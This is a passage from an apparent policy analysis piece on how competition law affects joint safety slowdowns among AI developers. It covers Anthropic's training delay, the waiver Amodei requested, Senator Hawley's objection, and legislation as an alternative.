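A developer that slows down alone breaks no such rule, so Anthropic's six-week training delay carried little legal risk. Gan's model implies that a joint slowdown would achieve more, but developers that agree to one risk a penalty under competition law. Even a failed suit would cost them money to defend and might expose what they told each other about safety, so their lawyers may advise them not to talk to each other at all.

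Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a waiver before starting them. Both may be right. Companies can already share test methods or warn each other about a security flaw without much legal risk, but a joint limit on the size or timing of training runs would be much harder to defend. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant a waiver to such powerful companies, because they could use it to stifle competition. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

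Hawley's worry is reasonable. Developers that agreed to delay their next models could save billions on computing and keep charging for the old ones, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a safety pause from a cartel. A waiver could reduce that danger by not covering agreements about prices or customers, and by letting officials attend the talks. Legislation that set the same pace for every developer would avoid the legal problem, because companies that obey a law haven't made an agreement with each other.
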